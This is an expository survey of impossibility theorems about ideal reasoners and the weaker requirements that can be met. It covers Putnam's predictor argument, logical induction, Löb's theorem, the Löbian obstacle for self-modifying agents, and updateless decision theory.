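# Impossibility results about ideal agents, and the weaker requirements that can be met

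## What it means for requirements on an agent to conflict

Theorists of reasoning and decision-making often study ideal agents, which are imagined reasoners with ample memory and time whose beliefs and choices are as good as possible. They usually describe such an agent by listing properties it should have, called desiderata or requirements. For instance, it should believe whatever it can prove, or learn to predict any pattern that a computer could generate. An impossibility result is a theorem showing that nothing could have all the properties on some list. The subject draws on mathematical logic, computability theory, probability and game theory, and many of its theorems build on Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

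The best-known theorem of this form is Kenneth Arrow's, which concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of several options into one collective ranking. Arrow wanted a rule that follows the voters when they are unanimous, ranks any two options based only on how the voters rank those two, and lets no single voter dictate the outcome. With three or more options, no rule meets all three conditions. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) restates the conflict by saying that a rule with all three properties will rank the options in a circle for some set of votes. After Arrow, people designing voting rules had to choose which condition to give up. Theorems about ideal agents have forced similar choices. Replacing a requirement with a weaker one is called a relaxation, and a good relaxation is weak enough for some agent to meet but strong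 enough to be worth meeting.

### From a wish to a condition

"A good reasoner notices patterns" is too vague to contradict anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963, needed something sharper. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, restates Putnam's two requirements for a predictor that observes a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives probabilities for the next digit. First, on every infinite sequence that some program could print, the probability the predictor gives to the digit that actually comes next should tend to 1. Second, the predictor should itself be a program. These are now conditions on a function p from finite strings of digits to probabilities, and whether any p meets both is a question with a yes or no answer. (The answer is no.)

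The translation is rarely innocent. "Every pattern" has become "every computable pattern", which Sterkenburg notes is an assumption about the sequences nature will produce.

The surest way to show that a list of conditions is consistent is to construct something that meets them all. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists 17 desiderata for a reasoner who is unsure about mathematics. Number 1 is that a program can compute the reasoner's beliefs as the reasoner refines them. Number 2 is that the beliefs become logically consistent in the limit of endless thought. Number 12 is that nobody can in practice run a betting scheme that drains the reasoner's money, and number 13 is that checking instance after instance of a true general claim brings the reasoner towards certainty about it. The paper presents an algorithm and proves that it satisfies the first twelve.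 The algorithm is far too slow to use, but its existence shows that those twelve don't contradict one another. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to meet only numbers 1 and 12, and proved that the other ten follow.

No algorithm can satisfy requirements 1, 2 and 13 together, so Garrabrant and colleagues dropped 13, though the theorem leaves open which of the three to drop. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had kept 13 in a 2013 proposal, and their probabilities turned out to have no computable approximation. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm also fails requirement 14, that it run efficiently, but they cite no theorem showing that this failure is unavoidable, so a better algorithm might meet it.

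Dropping a requirement resolves a conflict only if the remaining requirements don't imply it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) discusses three conditions on probabilities for arithmetical claims, and no assignment that a program can compute satisfies all three. Deleting the third doesn't help unless one also restates the first two. As usually stated, they assume that the only objects under discussion are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the third follows from that assumption.

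### Arithmetic, proof and truth

Several of the conflicts concern agents that reason by proof. The standard setting is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction. PA can express claims about programs because a program is a finite text, and we can code any text as a number. A claim such as "this program, given input 7, halts and returns 0" then becomes a claim about numbers. If the program does halt with that output, PA proves it, since a step-by-step record of the run serves as the proof.

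A program can check any proof in PA line by line, and can therefore list all the theorems of PA. But no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it will ever appear on the list. An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds of the actual numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether or not anyone can prove it. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.

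Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is added, but the resulting theory proves a falsehood. Nearly all mathematicians believe PA is sound, but PA cannot prove this. Löb's theorem, which matters for agents that build other agents, shows exactly how little of its own soundness a theory like PA can prove.

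Gödel also showed that PA leaves some sentences undecided, proving neither the sentence nor its negation. A reasoner might want to assign probabilities to these sentences. An assignment P is coherent if every theorem gets 1, every refutable sentence gets 0, and P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true. An undecided sentence may get 0.3, so long as its negation gets 0.7. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes coherence as consistency carried over from theories to probabilities, and as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach by thinking forever.

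A coherent reasoner must give the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 a probability of 0 or 1 before doing any calculation, because a calculation would settle it. No program can do this for every sentence. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the result as a forced choice between uncomputable probabilities and inconsistent ones. Requiring probability 1 for every arithmetical truth, instead of every theorem, is even harder to satisfy. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic even defines such an assignment.

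### Computable, and computable in the limit

A program computes a real-valued function if, given an input and a number n, it returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the right value. Limit-computability is weaker: the program must still return a fraction for every n, and the fractions must converge on the right value as n grows, but without any bound on the error at a particular n. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn about one another, defines f as limit-computable if some computable φ satisfies φ(x, n) → f(x) for every x.

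The halting problem illustrates the difference. Turing proved that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they halt. But a simple procedure can make guesses that are eventually right and stay right. At stage n, it runs the program for n steps, then answers "halts" if the program has stopped and "runs forever" if it hasn't. If the program halts at step 5,000,000, the first 4,999,999 guesses are wrong and all later ones are right, while if it never halts, every guess is right. However, someone who reads "runs forever" at stage one million cannot tell from that answer whether the program will halt later.

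Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied procedures that may revise their answer any finite number of times. Anyone who always trusts the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and ends up right, without ever being sure of it. Gold, in *Limiting recursion*, published in the same journal issue, described the same idea as solving a problem by an endless sequence of guesses. For the question of whether a program halts, the guess changes at most once, because "halts" is final. For the question "does program A halt while program B runs forever?", the guess can go from no to yes and back to no. For some questions that these procedures can answer, no fixed number of revisions is always enough.

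An intermediate grade is approximation from below. For example, a running count of how many of the first thousand programs have halted never exceeds the final total, so a count of 412 means "at least 412". Limit-computable quantities in general offer no such bound, so the current value may be too high or too low by any amount. Mercier and colleagues conclude that a probability of this kind is as useless to finite beings as one that arithmetic cannot define. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on ideal learning agents, instead treats limit-computability as the minimum that any ideal of a perfect agent must reach, because it guarantees an "anytime algorithm", which a user can stop at any point for a provisional answer. The two works agree on the mathematics but disagree about what an ideal is for.

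### A program that does the opposite

Many of the impossibility proofs use the diagonal argument. Suppose there is a perfect predictor, a program that takes the text of any program and always returns 0 or 1, and is correct whenever that program outputs 0 or 1. We can then write a program called Contrary that obtains a copy of its own text, which Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees is possible, and runs the predictor on it. Contrary outputs 1 if the predictor returns 0, and 0 if the predictor returns 1. The predictor is therefore wrong about Contrary, so no perfect predictor exists.

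A faster or more sophisticated predictor would have the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant compare the situation to mapping a road that is still under construction. Better surveying won't make the map accurate, because the builders will see it and build the road so as to contradict it.

The same trick shows that Putnam's two requirements conflict. Given a computable predictor p, we can build a sequence by computing, at each step, p's probabilities for 0 and 1, and appending a digit to which p gave 0.5 or less. A program can print this sequence, because p is itself a program. But p never gives the next digit a probability above 0.5, so its probabilities don't tend to 1. Arithmetic has its own version of Contrary, a sentence equivalent to "PA does not prove this sentence". If PA proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. So if PA is sound, the sentence is true and has no proof in PA.

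The argument needs a predictor that always answers, that gives definite answers, and that Contrary can run. Without any one of these, the contradiction no longer follows. A predictor that may stay silent never has to be wrong about Contrary. A predictor more powerful than any program can be right about all programs, since none of them can run it. However, *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that the contradiction returns once the programs being predicted can consult the predictor.

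The predictor's answer can also be random. Let x be the probability that the predictor returns 1. Contrary then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and the two probabilities match only when x = 1/2. Such a self-consistent value is called a fixed point, and the reflective oracles of Fallenstein and colleagues extend the idea to all programs that consult the oracle. The predictor has to output a random bit. If it prints the number 0.5 instead, Contrary can read the number and output 1 every time, and the sequence that defeats Putnam's predictor exploits this.

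### Weaker requirements, and what to ask of them

The coin toss is a probabilistic relaxation: the original requirement asked for the right answer, and the weaker one asks for the right odds.

Requiring an agent to meet a condition eventually, in the limit, rather than now can demand very little of it. *Inductive Coherence* points out that a procedure could give a theorem any probability until it finds a proof, then change the probability to 1, and still count as coherent in the limit.

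An approximate relaxation tolerates a small error. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, weighs every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit-computable. Ties are a large part of the reason. When two actions are equally good, increasingly accurate estimates of their values can keep changing which one ranks higher, so the choice never settles. If the policy's value only has to be within some small ε of the best, either action will do. The resulting agent is limit-computable, so tolerating a small error makes it possible to meet another relaxed requirement, convergence in the limit.

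Proving that something satisfies the weakened requirements is only the start of an assessment. A full assessment also covers what the relaxation gave up, what it regained, how computable the new object is, and what anyone can rely on at a finite time. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, is a good test case because one can read it as a way around the conflict that Putnam found.

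Solomonoff's method combines a vast family of predictors, giving each a starting weight and then shifting weight towards those that predict well. It fails Putnam's second requirement because the combined predictor is not computable, but it meets the first because that predictor converges on every sequence that a program can print. Its predictions are limit-computable, but Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to show that no program can approximate them from below.

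The blend has a strong guarantee over finite time if time is measured in digits observed. A predictor's loss is the sum of −log of the probability it gave to each digit that occurred. The blend's loss never exceeds any member's by more than −log w, where w is that member's starting weight. With a weight of 1/1024 and logarithms in base 2, the limit is 10 bits, however many digits have been observed. If time is measured in steps of computation, there is no guarantee, because nobody can tell how far the current approximation to the next prediction is from its final value.

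Sterkenburg turns this gap into a dilemma. Anyone using the method must at some point stop approximating and issue a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the method and that program together form a computable predictor, so Putnam's proof applies. If no program could make that decision, the method could never be carried out. Sterkenburg is not persuaded by the reply that Solomonoff found the best available trade-off. He argues that if both conditions really were requirements, we should conclude that there is no universal predictor.

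Demski and Garrabrant more readily accept models that nobody can run. They imagine a programmer complaining that a theorist's abstract model is intractable, when the theorist only wants to understand a feature that runnable models also have. This seems a good defence of studying such ideals, but it covers only those that share the relevant feature with real reasoners. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that AIXI does, because it is far bigger than the environments it reasons about, while an agent inside the world has to be smaller than the world.

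## Trusting a successor that uses the same theory

An agent that is part of its world can edit its own program, or build another agent and hand over control to it. AIXI leaves out both possibilities. Its definition assumes that every later version will keep maximising expected reward, so the model can't be used to decide whether a later version should be given control. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, drop that assumption. Their agent treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment, and it approves a change to itself only if it can prove that the change is safe.

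An agent's successor is whatever will act in its place. Two requirements on an agent look modest but conflict, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The first is that the agent's theory should be consistent. The second is that the agent should be able to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, provided nothing else is wrong with that successor. The second looks modest because an agent that accepts its own conclusions seems to have no grounds for rejecting the same conclusions when a copy reaches them.

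### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that contains Peano arithmetic (PA) and whose theorems a program can list, and let □A be the arithmetical sentence "T proves A". The sentence □A → A then expresses that T is sound for A, meaning that if T proves A, then A is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only if it also proves A.

The argument uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because a proof is a finite text and PA can check it.
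- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- T proves □A → □□A. This is the first fact over again, established this time inside T.

We can use a diagonal argument to construct a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → A), so L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". Now suppose T proves □A → A.

1. T proves L → (□L → A), which is half of the equivalence.
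2. T therefore proves □L → □(□L → A).
3. Splitting the implication inside the box, T proves □L → (□□L → □A).
4. T also proves □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give □L → □A.
6. Since T proves □A → A, it proves □L → A.
7. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
8. Hence T proves □L.
9. Steps 6 and 8 give A.

If A is the sentence 0 = 1, then □A → A means that T is consistent. The theorem then implies that any theory of this kind that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

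A version of the theorem also applies to agents with limited time, which can't search through proofs of any length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates this bounded version, due to Critch. Suppose a theory proves, for all large k, that if φ(k) has a proof within the length limit k, then φ(k) is true. Then for all large enough k the theory proves φ(k) within the limit. This can help programs cooperate. Take a program that cooperates with its opponent if it finds a proof, within the limit, that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Although each program's cooperation depends on the other's when it plays a copy of itself, a proof within the limit that they cooperate would make them cooperate. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so both programs find it and cooperate.

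### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares give their agent a fallback policy, which assigns a default action f(o) to every observation o. "Do nothing" is a natural default, since it is unlikely to destroy the world. The agent also has a suggester, a program that may be very clever but that nobody fully trusts. The suggester looks at o and proposes an action a, together with a formal proof in some theory T that

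EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of doing a after observing o. If the proof is valid, the agent does a, and otherwise it does f(o). The agent never has to calculate an expected utility. It only needs a definition of EU for the proofs to refer to.

Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. Amin makes a related proposal in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* for programs that can inspect and rewrite themselves, under which every modification must come with a proof.

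Now suppose that the action a installs a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, a fallback f′ and a theory T′. After the next observation o′, the successor will take some action s(o′). To approve a, the agent needs a proof in T of the inequality above, and the obvious argument goes like this:

1. The value of a is the average, over possible next observations o′, of EU′(o′, s(o′)), the value of what the successor will do. (The full version has an extra term for the chance that the successor breaks down before it can act.)
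2. If the successor used its fallback every time, that average would be at least EU(o, f(o)).
3. For every o′, either s(o′) is the fallback action f′(o′), or T′ proves that EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)). The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
4. Whatever T′ proves about such inequalities is true.
5. So EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)) for every o′, and with lines 1 and 2 this gives EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

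Lines 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment and the new fallback, and the agent may well be able to prove them. The problem is line 4, because although the agent's human designers took the same step when they trusted T, if T′ is T, the soundness of T's proofs has to be a theorem of T itself.

A diagonal argument produces a theory that asserts this. The theory extends ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with □A → A for every sentence A, where □A means that the extended theory proves A. By Löb's theorem, the extended theory proves every A, including 0 = 1. Limiting line 4 to inequalities about utility doesn't solve the problem either. By Löb's theorem, T then proves all of those inequalities, including that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the agent would be certain that its new fallback was the worst possible policy.

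If T and T′ are both plain ZFC, line 4 is missing, so the agent cannot justify a rewrite that keeps its proof checker and repairs something unrelated, however obviously safe the repair is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (2013).

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a simpler case. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly, so it knows that A is provable, but it can't conclude A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed. An agent deciding whether to hand over control can't do such a check, because it has to approve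 judgements that its successor hasn't made yet.

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a version of their agent whose fallback is to carry on unchanged, and argue that it has a second problem. The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on. But it can't prove that its own theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves anything. So it can't rule out that, if it carries on unchanged, its suggester might find a bogus proof that leads it to the best policy. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is better than carrying on.

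### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use an example to show that the problem isn't just a quirk of formal logic that a sensible agent could avoid by trusting its later self. An agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later with the same code.

In the procrastination paradox, the agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so the button is never pressed.

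The formal version uses the five lines above. Pressing has utility 1, the fallback is to press, and the utility of waiting is defined as the utility of whatever the same agent does next. If T proves its own soundness, it also proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing, so the agent waits.

An agent that uses plain ZFC can't complete this argument, so it presses the button, as its designers wanted. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. An agent that trusts its successors too little rejects some harmless upgrades, but one that trusts them too much may never achieve its goal, because each generation leaves the work to the next. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the aim of this research as reasoning about successors without inconsistency or conservatism. A proposal that overcomes the Löbian obstacle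 must therefore ensure that the agent still presses the button.

### Descending theories

The simplest relaxation lets the successor use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because line 4 is now an axiom of T₇ about T₆. The T₆ agent can approve a T₅ agent, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and cannot justify an eighth in this way. All of these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite number.

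An agent that starts from T₁₀₀₀ could rewrite itself a thousand times, but no more. Each version could also prove less than the one before it, which is a drawback for an agent meant to improve itself.

Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that Gödel's theorem allows an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next one consistent. The theorem does rule out a circle of such theories, because combining the proofs would let the first theory prove its own consistency. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence in which each theory proves the full soundness of the next, but Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that those theories are consistent but not sound.

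Albert Visser found a similar sequence, and Łełyk and Walsh's version of it shows how such a sequence is possible. The nth theory proves that the next one is sound unless some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, the exception never applies, so every theory in the sequence proves the soundness of the next. Visser's theories are not even sound for statements of the form "there is a number with a certain checkable property". An agent that used them could be certain that someone will press the button when nobody ever does.

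### Theories that trust the next one for some statements

Fallenstein, in work with Paul Christiano, kept the infinite sequence and made the theories sound by weakening what each one proves about the next. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The theory Tₙ is PA plus one axiom:

ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can prove ψ(n) by a direct check of n, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The index increases at each step, so an agent can keep moving to the next theory indefinitely.

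To show that these theories are consistent, Fallenstein first reasons inside ZFC and supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a least n at which ψ(n) fails. The extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing in this case, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA, and Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent". Each earlier theory likewise amounts to PA plus the statement that the next theory is consistent, and T₀ is reached after finitely many such steps. ZFC can prove all of these theories consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

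We now reason outside ZFC. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem would make it inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The other theories are then also consistent, since a contradiction in Tₙ₊₁ would produce one in Tₙ. Because every Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axiom of each Tₙ is true, so the theories are sound. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with showing that a sequence like this exists, in answer to a question of Gaifman's.

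Consistency is enough for a limited kind of trust. If Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that every Π₁ statement provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. A Π₁ statement has the form "for every l, C(l)", where a program can check the condition C(l) for each l. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved a false one. Then C(l) would fail for some particular l, PA could prove the failure by calculation, and Tₙ₊₁, which contains PA, would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in Tₙ. If the world is computable, "the AI does not destroy the world" is a Π₁ statement, because it means that for every time t, a check of the first t steps finds the world intact.

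"The button is eventually pressed" means that the agent presses it at some time t, which no finite period of waiting can refute. Because of this form, a consistent theory can prove that the agent will press the button even if it never does, so a proof in Tₙ₊₁ gives no reason to accept the statement in Tₙ.

Comparisons of utility look as if they have the wrong form too, since they involve the entire future. Fallenstein and Soares get round this with discounting. Let u(a, t) be the utility, between 0 and 1, that action a leads to at step t, and let γₜ be weights with a finite sum. The agent wants to prove that

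Σ γₜ u(a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ u(f, t),

where both sums run over all t, and f is the fallback action. This is equivalent to the statement that for all M and N,

Σₜ≤M γₜ u(a, t) + Σₜ>M γₜ ≥ Σₜ≤N γₜ u(f, t).

The left side is the most that a could be worth, given its steps up to M, and the right side is the least that f could be worth, given its steps up to N. If a is worse than f, the inequality holds for some finite M and N. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the first ten steps is worth at most 1/1024, so ten steps are enough to detect a shortfall of 0.01. If the utilities, the weights and the total weight are computable fractions, a program can check the inequality for each M and N, and the whole statement has the form that Tₙ trusts.

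Discounting also gives the agent a reason to press the button. Suppose it earns 1 at every step from the press onwards. Pressing immediately is then worth 1 and pressing one step later is worth 1/2, so "waiting is at least as good as pressing" is false, and no sound theory proves it. But discounting changes the goal, because the original agent didn't care when the button was pressed.

Whatever its goal, an agent using one of these theories approves only one step at a time. For any particular n, PA can prove that Tₙ justifies trusting Tₙ₊₁, but it can't prove the general statement that this holds for every n. The theories get weaker along the sequence, but not by much, since from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

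*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports a computable sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is sound for statements of the form "there is a t such that a checkable condition holds", and all the theories are in fact sound for such statements. "The button is eventually pressed" is one of these statements if a program can check whether the button is pressed at step t. In that case, if an agent using one of the theories proves that the button will be pressed, the agent is right.

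One more layer of quantifiers makes the sequence impossible. Suppose agent n presses the button exactly when Tₙ has no proof, of any length, that a later agent will press it. "A later agent presses" now means that there is a t such that every candidate proof fails. If each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound for statements of this shape, then Tₙ proves that either agent n + 1 presses the button or Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will, in which case soundness implies that one will. So Tₙ proves that a later agent presses, and agent n doesn't press. Since this holds for every n, nobody presses, and T₀ has proved something false. No sequence of theories that a program can list, all of them sound for statements of this shape, can have each theory prove that the next is sound for them. Łełyk and Walsh attribute the general theorem to earlier work by Pakhomov and Walsh. Some sequences that no program can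 list avoid this result, depending on how the theories refer to one another, but they are of little use to an agent that has to write down its successor's theory.

### One theory with an unspecified number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes parametric polymorphism, a construction that uses the same theory for every generation of agents. The theory has an extra symbol κ, which stands for a natural number that the axioms don't specify. Under its axioms of trust, if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true, so an agent using the theory can trust the theory's proofs after lowering κ by one.

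This avoids Löb's theorem because the theory never proves that κ > 0. It proves only "if κ > 0, then this theory is consistent". Induction on κ shows that every theorem is true whichever number κ stands for. At κ = 0 the trust axioms don't apply, so every theorem follows from the rest of the theory. At κ = 1 the trust axioms only require that the theorems hold at κ = 0, which they do. The same reasoning applies to each larger number in turn.

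A goal with a time limit shows how this helps. Suppose an agent requires a proof that nothing will go wrong in the next κ steps. Its successor starts one step later and has the same requirement. The agent can trust the successor's proof for only κ − 1 steps, but it can check the current step directly, which brings the total to κ. The agent can therefore approve a successor with the same theory and standard, and each successor can do the same indefinitely. The button causes no trouble here because the statement "someone will press the button within κ steps" is false when κ = 0, so the theory never proves it and no agent can use it as a reason to wait.

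The drawback is that the agent can't prove κ is at least 1, even though we can see from outside that its safety proof holds for any number of steps we choose.

### Licensing actions with something weaker than truth

Weaver changes what a proof has to establish before the agent may act. A rule that let the agent act on a proof that A is provable, whenever it could act on a proof of A, would be too weak. That rule covers the machine and its theorem-proving assistant, but Weaver describes two cases in which action seems justified and the rule doesn't allow it. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that A(n) is provable for each number n, without being able to prove that A(n) holds for all n.

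Weaver's own solution adds a predicate W to the theory, where W(A) means that A is assertible (there is a perfect justification for asserting it). A implies W(A), but the theory has no axiom that W(A) implies A. The logic for sentences containing W is intuitionistic, so it doesn't assume that each of them is either true or false. Adding an axiom that all the main axioms are assertible lets the theory prove a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible, which is a statement of its own soundness with "assertible" in place of "true".

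The theory stays consistent because it lacks the step from W(A) to A. Consider a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible, since A implies W(A), but it would also not be assertible. So the theory refutes L, which means it proves W(L). If it also had W(L) → L, it would prove L and contradict itself.

The agent then follows a new rule: if A licenses an action, so does W(A). This settles both awkward cases. For example, A and "A is provable" each imply W(A), so "either A is true or A is provable" licenses any action that A licenses. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves W(A), W(W(A)), or any further application of W for a false sentence A of arithmetic, so the rule never leads the agent to act on a false arithmetical claim.

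Handing over control is harder, because an agent reasoning about a successor that acts only on proofs that its actions lead to the goal G can conclude W(G) but not G. Each hand-over adds another W. Weaver lets the first agent act on a proof of G under κ₁ layers of W, the second on a proof under κ₂ layers, and so on, with axioms stating that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, without end. These axioms don't lead to a contradiction, even though natural numbers can't decrease forever, because a proof can use only finitely many of the axioms, and any finite set of them is true of some natural numbers.

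Weaver suggests reading κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number", and admits that the system is nonstandard. Weaver says Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions are nonstandard too, and suspects that this is unavoidable for the problem as they posed it. The guarantee is also weaker than it was for a single agent, because Weaver assumes without proof that the two main theorems carry over to the theory with the κs. A more cautious option in the same paper is to let the second agent think but not act. It then becomes a theorem-proving assistant, and the simpler rule is enough.

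### Allowing a little uncertainty

All these relaxations still require a proof before the agent acts. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem need not hold for a reasoner who works with probabilities.

To see which step fails, replace "T proves A" with "the reasoner gives A a probability of at least 1 − a", for some small a. Löb's proof used the fact that T proves □A → □□A. The natural counterpart is that if the reasoner gives A a probability of at least 0.96, it is almost certain that this probability is at least 0.96 − ε, where ε can be as small as one likes but not zero.

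The sentence L now needs a probability threshold, so let L be equivalent to "if the probability of L is at least 0.95, then A". Because the reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities is slightly imprecise, the first six steps of the proof establish only "if the probability of L is at least 0.96, then A", or the same statement with another threshold above 0.95. This is weaker than L, and step 7 requires the two to be the same, so the proof fails there.

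A simple counterexample shows that no other proof can reach Löb's conclusion either. Suppose a reasoner knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it knows that its probability for 0 = 1 is less than, say, 0.01. It can therefore prove "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for this reasoner, the reasoner would have to prove 0 = 1. PA can't use the same argument, because it can't prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

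This shows only that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out the reasoner; it doesn't construct one. Christiano and colleagues constructed probabilities with approximate knowledge of themselves in 2013, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects that system in nearly the same form as it affects theories. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the same failure for agents that consult a reflective oracle. The oracle's answers can be consistent with one another and give probability 1 to a later agent pressing the button, even though no agent ever presses it. Uncertainty therefore removes the inconsistency, but agents can still trust their successors without good reason.

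*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about AI systems that improve themselves, relaxes the requirement further. It drops exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

### Agents that have no wish to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent that maximises expected utility would ever strictly prefer to change how it will act later. If it wouldn't, it trusts its later self, and they say that its design "tiles", like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor.

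Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent judges its options by the beliefs it had before making any observations, so it does what it would have wanted to commit itself to. In Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, where a policy specifies a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself, as long as utility depends only on how the agent behaves and not on how it came to behave that way. They call this condition a fairness assumption. Some such assumption is necessary because an environment could punish agents for not rewriting themselves.

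The theorem is nearly trivial, as they acknowledge, because a single calculation settles everything in advance and no agent has to trust another. They want a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

The earlier version, UDT 1.0, comes closer, because it chooses its response to each observation separately. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone offers the agent a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and offers the buttons again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, it presses red in this one too. The agent would have good reason to rewrite itself, so any theorem about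 UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

Their main theorem concerns an action m that rewrites the agent's response to one other observation o′, so that the agent will do x there. The argument compares m with ordinary actions in five steps:

1. Rewriting is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite, given that the agent does x at o′ anyway. (This is a sharper fairness assumption.)
2. That is worth no more than the best available pair of actions, an ordinary one now and any one at o′.
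3. The best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, given that at o′ the agent does whatever belongs to the best pair. Demski and colleagues call this Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The agent is certain that this action at o′ is also the one it would choose by considering o′ alone. (This excludes the red and green buttons.)
5. The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at o′, so the condition in step 3 tells it nothing new, and m is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

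The theorem also assumes that a rewrite changes only one response, and that the new response isn't itself a rewrite. Demski and colleagues expect that others can loosen this restriction, but not remove it for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

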